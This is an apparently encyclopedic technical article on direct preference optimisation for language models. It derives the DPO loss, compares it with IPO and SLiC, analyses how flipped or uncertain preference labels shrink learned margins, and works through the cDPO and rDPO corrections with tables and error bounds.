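# Direct preference optimisation with several preference dimensions or noisy labels

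## How DPO learns from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), at the time the usual way of turning a text predictor into an assistant. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards responses that score well. DPO trains the language model directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, using much the same loss as a yes-or-no classifier.

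Standard DPO treats every judgement as correct, but some are wrong, and many combine several criteria, such as helpfulness and safety, into a single verdict. Researchers have changed the loss to handle both problems, and their changes are hard to follow without knowing the standard version.

Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A human annotator, or a model acting as judge, compared the two responses and picked one. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used for their dialogue experiments, contains about 170,000 conversations that each end in such a pair. The label records only which response was picked, so it is the same whether the annotator found one much better or could barely choose between them.

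### The Bradley-Terry model

Learning from picks takes some assumption about where they come from. Rafailov and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

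P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4, but no finite difference gives 100%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

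### From the reward to the loss

The starting point is the objective of RLHF. Developers want a model π whose responses earn a high reward but which stays close to a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could start producing text on which the reward is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

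This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)) ]

That average would itself be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to 1 over all possible responses. It does not, so one divides it by its sum, Z(x), known as the partition function. The objective is then a true KL divergence minus log Z(x), and nothing π does can alter Z(x). A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is

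π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. As β grows without limit, the best model approaches the reference model. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes both extremes. The formula is of little direct use because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could produce.

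DPO comes from running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward still contains β log Z(x), but Z(x) depends on the prompt, not the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the β log Z(x) terms cancel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this cancellation as the algebraic reason that DPO doesn't need an explicit reward model.

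What remains is a formula for the probability of a human preference that contains only two language models. Put the model in training, π, in place of the unknown optimum, and call

β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

the implicit reward of response y. The margin m of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. According to the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator's pick had probability σ(m). Training should make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the pairs,

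loss = −log σ(m)

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this substitution loses no generality, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. Rewards that differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal model, and exactly one reward in each such group has the form of an implicit reward. The proof concerns the optimum over all possible distributions, but real networks cannot represent every distribution, and developers often train only a small part of the weights. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) points out that a model restricted in this way may not reach the optimum in the formula.

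### One pair, worked through

Suppose that partway through training the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), is +4 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one. The chosen response is then about 55 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about a seventh as likely. Factors of this size are ordinary for whole responses, because a log-ratio of +4 spread over 200 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) averages only 0.02 per token.

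Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default. The implicit rewards are then 0.4 and −0.2, and the margin is

m = 0.1 × (4 − (−2)) = 0.6

The model's implied probability for the annotator's pick is σ(0.6), about 0.65, and the loss is −log σ(0.6), about 0.44. At the start of training, when the model and the reference were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was log 2, about 0.69.

How hard does this pair still pull? The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), so the gradient of the loss is

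−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m), the gradient weight, sets how strongly the pair moves the model. Here it is σ(−0.6), about 0.35, down from 0.5 at the start. If the model had ranked the pair the wrong way round, the weight would be 0.65 at a margin of −0.6 and 0.95 at a margin of −3. Pairs that the model ranks against their labels therefore count most, which is sensible only if the labels are right. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

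The coefficient β, which weights the KL term, also scales the margin. If β rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the log-ratios of +4 and −2 give a margin of 3 and a gradient weight of only 0.05. When β is large, even a small departure from the reference model in favour of the preferred response leaves the pair with little gradient weight.

The loss depends only on m, so log-ratios of −2 for the chosen response and −8 for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.6, with the same loss and gradient weight. Yet the chosen response is now seven times less likely than under the reference model. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF, shows this in practice with a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, in which the margin widens while the probability of the chosen response can still fall.

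### IPO and SLiC: other functions of the same margin

The function applied to m does not have to be −log σ. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treated the choice as an old question from statistics about which smooth or piecewise-linear function should replace the count of misclassified pairs. DPO uses the logistic loss, and two well-known alternatives use the squared loss and the hinge loss.

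Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied it to human preferences, comparing the raw log-probabilities of the two responses without a reference model and using a separate term to keep the model near its starting point. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) then divided each probability by the reference model's, which makes the hinge loss a function of m like the others. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), uses the squared loss.

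The table lists each function and its upward push on the margin, which is the negative of the function's slope. A negative push lowers the margin.

| Method | Function of the margin | Push at m = 0 | Push at m = 0.6 | Push at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO (squared) | (m − ½)² | 1 | −0.2 | −5 |

The last column holds the important difference. DPO keeps pushing at every margin, ever more weakly. The hinge loss stops at m = 1. IPO has a target, and a pair that overshoots it gets pulled back, as the worked pair with its margin of 0.6 would be. (Tang and colleagues write the target as 1 instead of ½, because they scale β by a factor of two. The method is the same.)

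Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to address a problem with DPO when preferences are almost deterministic. If annotators prefer one response with probability p, the margin that minimises the DPO loss is log(p/(1 − p)). This is about 1.39 for p = 0.8, but infinite for p = 1. An infinite margin gives the rejected response a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer works. This can happen even when true preferences are far from certain, because each pair usually has only one label. The observed frequency is then always 0 or 1, so a response that 80% of people would choose looks the same in the data as one that everybody would choose.

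IPO maximises the probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed 1, instead of a reward that can grow without limit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) still gives this as the intuition for preferring IPO, since a bounded preference cannot outweigh the KL term the way an unbounded implicit reward can. For a prompt with only two possible responses, the best IPO margin is p − ½, where p is the probability that the first response is preferred to the second. If p is 0.8 but is mistaken for 1, the best IPO margin rises from 0.3 to 0.5, while DPO's rises from 1.39 to infinity.

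Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on toy problems, with three actions in place of responses and three recorded preferences (a over b, b over c and a over c). DPO learned to choose a every time at every strength of regularisation they tried, whereas IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when the regularisation was strong. They did not train a language model. They suggested that RLHF may be less affected than DPO because its reward model tends to underfit and so does not assign infinite rewards.

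Tang and colleagues trained language models on summarisation, and the gap mostly closed. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth, trained with each loss over a wide range of β, and plotted quality against distance from the reference model. Each loss gave a curve that rose and then fell, with similar peaks at similar distances. The losses needed different values of β, around 1 for the squared loss and around 10 for most others. Tang and colleagues argue that the gap closed because preferences in practice are "almost never deterministic". That only partly answers the objection, since single labels look deterministic even when people are divided. The rest of the answer is probably that a network shares its weights across prompts, so similar pairs with opposite labels limit each other's margins. These results are from early 2024, on models that are now old, so they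 are weak evidence about current ones, but the mathematics of the infinite margin still holds.

### Two assumptions behind the loss

Minimising the DPO loss is maximum-likelihood estimation only if each label comes about as the Bradley-Terry model describes, through a single random draw in which the response with the higher reward wins with probability σ of the difference in rewards. The model allows for annotators who disagree often on close pairs and rarely on lopsided ones. It does not allow for an annotator who misreads the instructions and marks the worse response on an easy pair as often as on a hard one. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) names the reliance on Bradley-Terry as a drawback of both DPO and RLHF, because real preferences can violate it. Developers can still use the loss without believing the assumption, as *Synthetic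 Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* openly does. Its labels are deterministic choices by construction, and the Bradley-Terry likelihood is only a criterion for fitting them. But σ(m) then no longer gives the probability that a person would agree with the label.

DPO also assumes that all the labels reflect one scalar reward, which gives each response a single number. Under this assumption, if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must also usually prefer A to C. If one annotator picked the more helpful answer and another picked the safer one, the model has to fit both picks with the same scale. IPO drops the Bradley-Terry formula, but it still fits one number per response, the response's average chance of winning.

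## What wrong labels do to standard DPO

The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement between annotators when two responses are close in quality, but not for labelling mistakes. Papers on preference data use "noise" to mean either of these, or systematic errors, although each affects standard DPO differently.

### Random flips, uncertain labels and pair-dependent flips

The simplest model of noise reverses each label with the same probability ε, the flip rate, regardless of the prompt or responses. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, call the result ε-mislabelled data. This model suits errors such as careless clicks or swapped pairs, which can happen even on easy comparisons (*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026).

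Im and Li also define ω-uncertain data, in which annotators pick response A over response B with probability

σ((r(A) − r(B)) / ω)

where r is the true reward. Setting ω = 1 gives back the Bradley-Terry model, so at that value DPO's assumption holds and there is nothing to correct. A larger ω brings every pick closer to a coin toss. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses noise of this kind, which falls mostly on near-equal responses, in its tests and calls it more realistic than uniform flipping.

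Flips can also depend on the pair in other ways. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) ties the chance of a flip to the content and to the relation between the two responses. For example, annotators who favour long answers would err mostly when the worse response is longer. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives each pair its own flip probability. This probability is constant for random flips and depends only on the gap in reward for uncertain labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that real annotation errors are structured and predictable, and that researchers often assume random flips because they understand the real mechanisms poorly.

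### Disagreement is not an error rate

Papers in this field often repeat that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives that range and supports it with a table of earlier results. The table's figure for human labels, 19–37%, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which measured agreement between annotators rather than error. The annotators, mostly graduate students, agreed with one another 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time.

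Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, also inferred label noise from disagreement. They compared human annotators, two language models and the original labels on pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, which they interpreted as roughly 25–45% noise.

That reading works only if one of the two annotators is always right. Suppose instead that every pair has a correct answer and both annotators miss it independently at rate ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

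A = (1 − ε)² + ε², which gives ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 76% then implies an error rate of 14%, and agreement of 57% implies 31%. Even these figures assume that every disagreement involves a mistake. If 80% of people prefer response A, two people picked at random agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), even if neither makes a mistake.

The true error rate could also be higher than disagreement suggests, because annotators with the same bias agree on the same wrong answers. The study of LLM judges found a strong shared bias in 2023 models. When shown two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did so less than half the time with the default prompt, and mostly favoured whichever answer came first.

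In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found diverging preferences on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. When they classified a sample by hand, the usual causes were length, formatting, taste and vague prompts. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites the work as evidence that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of disagreements. If it explained a full 25%, annotator mistakes would account for disagreement on about 10% of MultiPref's pairs and 6% of HelpSteer2's. Neither figure includes mistakes that all the annotators shared. Lasting differences between people need remedies other than error correction.

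Most developers cannot make even this estimate. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that datasets with several annotators per pair rarely keep each person's label. The 20–40% figure is therefore best read as a range for disagreement and is a poor guide to ε.

### The best margin under noisy labels

Suppose a pair has a true probability p that people prefer A to B, but the recorded labels favour A with probability q. Since the labels can now go either way, let m be the margin in favour of A throughout. The average DPO loss on this pair is

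−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

Its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − q. The loss is lowest where σ(m) = q, which means

m = log(q / (1 − q))

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives this result and compares it with log(p/(1 − p)), the best margin on clean labels. DPO fits the preferences in the data, so any gap between q and p carries over into the model.

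With random flips, a label favours A if a pick of A survived or a pick of B got reversed:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The ideal margin falls from log 9 ≈ 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. With β = 0.1, the gap between the two responses' log-ratios shrinks from about 22 to 10.5.

The table gives the best margin for other combinations.

| True probability p | No flips | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
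|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Wrong labels shrink the margin most when the preference is clear. At a flip rate of 20%, the pair with p = 0.6 loses about 40% of its margin and the pair with p = 0.99 loses about 70%. The model still ranks the better response higher, but by a much smaller margin.

Uncertain labels shrink all margins by the same factor. With these labels, q is σ((r(A) − r(B))/ω), so the best margin is the true difference in reward divided by ω. Training gives the same model as clean Bradley-Terry labels would with β multiplied by ω, so dividing β by ω undoes the shrinkage. Changing β can't undo random flips, because they shrink large margins more than small ones.

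### Random flips below 50% never reverse the best margin

Subtracting ½ from both sides of the formula for random flips gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If 0 < ε < ½, the factor 1 − 2ε is between 0 and 1, so q is on the same side of ½ as p but closer to it. Since log(q/(1 − q)) is zero at q = ½ and rises with q, the best margin keeps its sign and moves towards zero. If p = ½, the best margin stays at zero. At ε = ½, every best margin is zero and the labels carry no information.

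The same factor, 1 − 2ε, appears in IPO. For a prompt with two possible responses, flipped labels change the best margin from p − ½ to (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). In the worked example, this margin falls from 0.4 to 0.24.

The proof needs flips that are equally likely in both directions, and pair-dependent noise can break this condition. Qu and colleagues allow for two flip rates:

q = (1 − ε_A)p + ε_B(1 − p)

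Here ε_A is the chance that a pick of A gets reversed, and ε_B is the chance that a pick of B does. With p = 0.9, ε_A = 0.45 and ε_B = 0, q is 0.495, so the best margin now slightly favours B even though both flip rates are below 50%.

Standard DPO can also learn the wrong ranking when the average flip rate is low. Suppose a third of the pairs have a flip rate of 60% and the rest have none. The average is 20%, but in the affected third a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.42, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to −0.32. More data of the same kind would only make the model more likely to learn the wrong ranking for those pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports a similar failure in simulations, where none of the methods it compared recovered the true direction of preference when flips depended on features of the pair and the flip rate reached 40%.

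### Why finite data still suffers

The sign argument implies that DPO should still rank responses correctly even when many labels are randomly flipped, but it assumes that each pair has enough labels for the correct ones to outnumber the wrong ones. Most pairs have only one label. If that label is wrong, the margin that minimises the pair's loss is minus infinity, and only correctly labelled pairs elsewhere in the data keep the model from moving towards it.

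The gradient weight makes the problem worse because it is largest where the model contradicts the label. At a learned margin of 2.20 in favour of A, a label for A has a weight of about 0.10 and a label for B about 0.90. If B is the wrong answer, the wrong label has nine times the weight of a right one. Liang and colleagues trace DPO's sensitivity to noise to this weighting. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that ambiguous pairs can also cause strong updates once a model has overfitted. A low margin may mean that a pair is hard or that its label is wrong, and DPO treats the two cases alike. DPO turns a flipped pair's error into "a direct gradient on the policy" (the model being trained), according to *PLC-DPO* (2026).

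This imbalance comes from weighting pairs by the model's errors, which is also how DPO reaches the correct margin when the labels are sound. With p = 0.9 and no flips, the correct margin is 2.20. At that margin, nine labels in ten pull towards A with a weight of 0.10 and the tenth pulls back with a weight of 0.90, so the forces cancel.

What a flip costs follows from a formula that Zhu and colleagues give for the gradient bias, the average difference between the gradient on noisy data and the gradient on clean data:

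bias = E[flip probability × (gradient with the label reversed − gradient with the correct label)]

In DPO, reversing a correct label at margin m adds a pull of σ(m) in the wrong direction and removes a pull of σ(−m) in the right one. These always add up to 1, so for a given pair of responses, the effect of a flip doesn't depend on the margin. But as the margin grows during training, σ(−m) shrinks, so correct labels oppose the flipped ones less strongly.

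In a batch where 20% of the labels are wrong, the right labels start with four times the total weight of the wrong ones, because every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. Once the model reaches a margin of 3 in favour of the truth on every pair, the right labels contribute 0.8 × 0.05 and the wrong ones 0.2 × 0.95, which is about five times as much. From then on, the model can lower its loss mainly by memorising the wrong labels.

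An experiment by Liang and colleagues fits this account. They flipped 20% of the labels in TL;DR and trained Mistral-7B with DPO. With GPT-4 as judge, the model's win rate against the dataset's chosen summaries fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three. For Llama-2-7B it fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. The losses on flipped and clean pairs also grew more alike during training, which is what memorisation would produce. Both models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the mechanism comes from the loss, not the model.

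### An early measurement of the damage

Gao and colleagues had already measured how performance falls as noise rises. They trained T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters and was small even by 2024 standards, on summarisation and on helpful dialogue. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, so they knew exactly which labels were wrong. In experiments that flip labels in an existing dataset, the total number of errors is unknown because the dataset already contains an unknown number of them.

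The experiments tested random flips, uncertain labels, and labels from a labeller who scores each response with some Gaussian error and picks the one with the higher score. They measured the win rate against the model before DPO. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise, where win rates stayed above 50%, but made it worse when the labels were completely random.

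The steepening is roughly what we would expect from the factor 1 − 2ε. Increasing the share of wrong labels from zero to 10% removes a fifth of the signal, while increasing it from 40% to 50% removes all the signal that is left.

The three kinds of noise did similar damage at equal rates, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise rate matters, not the type. This conclusion may not extend to systematic bias, which can reverse a pair's best margin. None of the three kinds can do this, because they all keep the chance of a flip at or below 50% on every pair.

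Strengthening regularisation by raising β or the dropout rate (the share of the network's units that training switches off at random) brought no general benefit and sometimes made results worse. Discarding pairs on which the reward model had low confidence helped against uncertain labels and Gaussian error, even when it removed more than half of the data. It did not help against random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The filter also used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, an advantage no developer has in practice.

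### Im and Li's guarantee

Im and Li asked how much noise DPO can tolerate before it ranks new pairs wrongly. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, and bounds the risk R, which is the probability that the trained model gives a new, correctly labelled pair a margin of zero or less.

The theorem describes a simplified task with two possible answers, each a single token. Half of the prompts call for one answer and half for the other. The model represents each prompt as a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The vectors for each kind of prompt cluster around a mean direction, following a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. The angle between the two mean directions is 2φ, and γ measures how tight the clusters are. Each of the N training labels is flipped independently with probability ε. Training changes only the last layer and stops early.

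If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the risk satisfies

R ≤ c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c, as long as

ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". The bound on R doesn't contain ε. For well-separated data with enough samples, the error stays near zero until the flip rate comes close to 50%, and the more data there is, the closer it can come.

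For looser clusters, or more noise, the need for data grows at least in proportion to

1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²)

leaving out logarithmic factors. Compared with clean labels, a flip rate of 20% then calls for about 2.8 times as much data, 40% for 25 times and 45% for 100 times. The reason is that flips scale the average signal down by 1 − 2ε, while random error shrinks only with the square root of N.

The proof depends heavily on stopping early. At the start of training, all margins are zero and every pair has the same gradient weight, so the update is close to a plain vote among the labels. The theorem covers only the period in which the model's decision boundary has barely turned from the direction set by that vote. DPO amplifies wrong labels later in training, after the period the guarantee covers.

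The formal conditions are also much stricter than "well separated" suggests. One requires cos φ to be less than γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always below 1/5, so the two mean directions must be at least 157° apart. Another requires tan φ to be no greater than √(log N). Both can hold only if log N exceeds 24, which requires more than 26 billion training pairs. The theorem explains why separation and sample size matter, but no preference dataset comes close to meeting its conditions, so the practical evidence has to come from the experiments.

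Im and Li trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, on Anthropic's persona evaluations. These are statements that a model with a given trait would or would not endorse. They chose one trait with poorly separated examples ("desire to remove safety precautions") and one with well-separated examples ("willingness to make acausal trades"). Acausal trades are bargains between parties who cannot communicate. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of five points, trained for two passes with β = 0.1, and averaged ten runs.

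As the flip rate rose, accuracy on the well-separated trait stayed steady for longer before falling. Accuracy on the other trait soon began to fall almost linearly. The pattern was similar for DPO, IPO and SLiC, and for both uncertain labels and random flips.

Separation also depends on the model. On the poorly separated trait, the distance between the two groups' mean vectors was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Models with greater separation were also more robust to flipped labels. Im and Li therefore suggest measuring separation before training and using a noise-corrected loss where it is low. However, their test used answers of at most six tokens. Two long responses to an open question may differ in many ways at once, so the distance between means could be a weaker guide there.

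## Correcting the loss for a known rate of wrong labels

Random label flips shrink DPO's learned margins by an amount that depends only on the true preference probability and the flip rate ε, so a developer who knows ε can try to correct for the flips in the loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) both combine the loss on the recorded label with the loss on the reversed label. cDPO adds the reversed term and rDPO subtracts it, so they move the learned margins in opposite directions.

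Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss at margin m. Reversing a label changes the sign of the margin, so the loss on the reversed label is ℓ(−m). Because σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m, the two are linked by

ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m

With this identity, each method reduces to the DPO loss plus a straight line in m.

### cDPO smooths the label

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed cDPO in a short note in 2023. It uses label smoothing, an older technique from classification that trains towards a target slightly short of certainty. cDPO treats the recorded pick as right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε:

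cDPO loss = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm

The slope of the added line is ε, so cDPO's gradient weight is DPO's minus ε:

σ(−m) − ε

This weight reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Above that value the weight is negative, so training on the pair reduces its margin.

IPO also gives every pair a fixed target margin, ½, which equals cDPO's target when ε ≈ 0.38. Both methods remove the infinite margin that DPO assigns to a pair with a single label, but IPO reduces margins above its target much more strongly. At a margin of 3, IPO's push is −5, while cDPO's at ε = 0.2 is only −0.15 and can never go below −0.2.

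cDPO does not recover the margin that clean labels would give, however. Take the earlier pair, which people prefer one way with probability p = 0.9, and a flip rate of 20%. The recorded labels favour the better response with probability q = 0.74. cDPO then smooths each of these labels, which lowers the average target to

0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644

The cDPO loss is minimised at a margin of log(0.644/0.356) ≈ 0.59. Standard DPO gives 1.05 on the same labels, and the correct value is 2.20, so cDPO makes the error worse. This is because the flips in the data already multiply the target's distance from ½ by 1 − 2ε, and cDPO multiplies it by 1 − 2ε again.

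### rDPO removes the bias

Chowdhury and colleagues looked instead for a loss whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the clean label. Call this unknown loss L. If m is the margin in favour of the correct label, L has to satisfy

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = ℓ(m)

The same equation must hold with m and −m exchanged. Solving the two together gives

L(m) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

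To check that this is unbiased, substitute it into the left-hand side of the first equation and multiply by 1 − 2ε:

(1 − ε)²ℓ(m) − ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) + ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − ε²ℓ(m)

The middle terms cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives the clean loss ℓ(m).

The identity for ℓ(−m) turns the formula into

rDPO loss = ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

so the gradient weight is DPO's plus a constant:

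σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

For the pair with p = 0.9, the average rDPO loss on noisy labels is the same function of m as the average DPO loss on clean labels, so its minimum is at the correct margin, 2.20.

Chowdhury and colleagues also considered the exact likelihood of a noisy label, which gives the loss −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]. By Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms), cDPO's loss is an upper bound on this one. They rejected both losses as biased estimates of the clean loss. The objection to the exact-likelihood loss is weaker than it sounds, because only its value is biased, and with enough data its minimum is also at the correct margin of 2.20. The drawback of this loss is that it isn't convex in m, whereas the rDPO loss is.

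### How the gradient weights compare

The table shows the weights for ε = 0.2. A margin of −3 describes a pair that the model confidently ranks against its label.

| Margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

Neither correction identifies which labels are wrong, since each shifts every weight by the same amount. rDPO even gives flipped pairs more weight than DPO does, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. It works because it also gives more weight to correct pairs, which outnumber the flipped ones.

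In the earlier batch, 20% of the labels are wrong and the model has reached a margin of 3 in favour of the truth on every pair. Under DPO, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones about five to one. Under rDPO, the correct labels push the margin up with a total weight of about 0.30 and the wrong ones push it down with about 0.26. The net upward push of about 0.05 is the same as clean labels would have produced. Under cDPO, even the correct labels push the margin down, because it is above the target of 1.39.

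### What rDPO costs

rDPO's gradient weight decreases as the margin m grows, but only down to its constant term, on flipped pairs as well as correct ones. At ε = 0.2, the weight stays above ⅓ however large m becomes, so the loss on a single recorded pair falls without limit. DPO also has no finite optimum for a pair with one label, but its gradient weight approaches zero as m grows.

Extra labels for each pair don't necessarily solve this. The rDPO loss on a pair has a finite minimum only if the share of labels for the winning response is below 1 − ε. If nine out of ten annotators prefer the same response and ε is 0.2, the implied true probability is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6 ≈ 1.17, which no margin can produce.

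The corrected loss is unbiased only when averaged over random label flips with the model held fixed. Once a network has trained on particular labels, its margins depend on which ones were flipped, and the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies to the loss on those pairs. A model large enough to memorise its training set could drive the margins towards infinity on wrongly labelled pairs as well as correctly labelled ones. Early stopping prevents this, as do similar pairs with opposite labels, but the loss itself does not.

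The same correction is safer in IPO. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their formula works for any loss on the margin, including IPO's squared loss and SLiC's hinge loss. For IPO, the algebra gives

m² + ¼ − m / (1 − 2ε)

which has its minimum at m = ½ / (1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, the correction moves IPO's target from 0.5 to 0.83, which is still finite. Smoothing the labels would have moved it to 0.3. The corrected hinge loss is unbounded, like rDPO's.

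Removing the bias also increases the variance. For a pair with margin m, a flip changes the rDPO loss by m/(1 − 2ε), so the standard deviation of the loss is

|m| · √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε)

At a margin of 3, the standard deviation of rDPO's loss on a single pair is 2.0 for ε = 0.2 and 7.3 for ε = 0.4, while the clean loss it estimates is only 0.05. The standard deviation of the gradient is 1/(1 − 2ε) times DPO's. Averaging out this noise takes many pairs.

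### The error bound

Chowdhury and colleagues turned this cost into a guarantee. Suppose developers train only the last layer of a model, so that log-probabilities are linear in d parameters, on n noisy pairs. If the reference model's responses cover the relevant features well, then with high probability the trained model's expected reward falls short of the best model's by at most

O( √κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n) )

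Here κ measures how poorly the reference model covers the features. The constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the model can reach. Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for DPO on clean labels, which Chowdhury and colleagues describe as the first of its kind.

To keep the bound at a given level, n has to grow in proportion to

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

Im and Li found the same factor for losses with no correction, so rDPO doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to offset the noise. However, Im and Li bounded the chance of ranking a new pair wrongly, while Chowdhury and colleagues bounded the loss of reward, which also depends on the size of the margins. DPO can rank pairs correctly with margins that are too small.

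The bound is more informative about scaling than about any real training run. The slope γ is 0.045 at a margin of 3 but only 0.0025 at a margin of 6, so allowing margins of 6 instead of 3 makes the bound about 18 times looser. When training changes the whole network rather than just its last layer, the parameter estimate has an additional error term that doesn't vanish as data accumulates. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows ε exactly.

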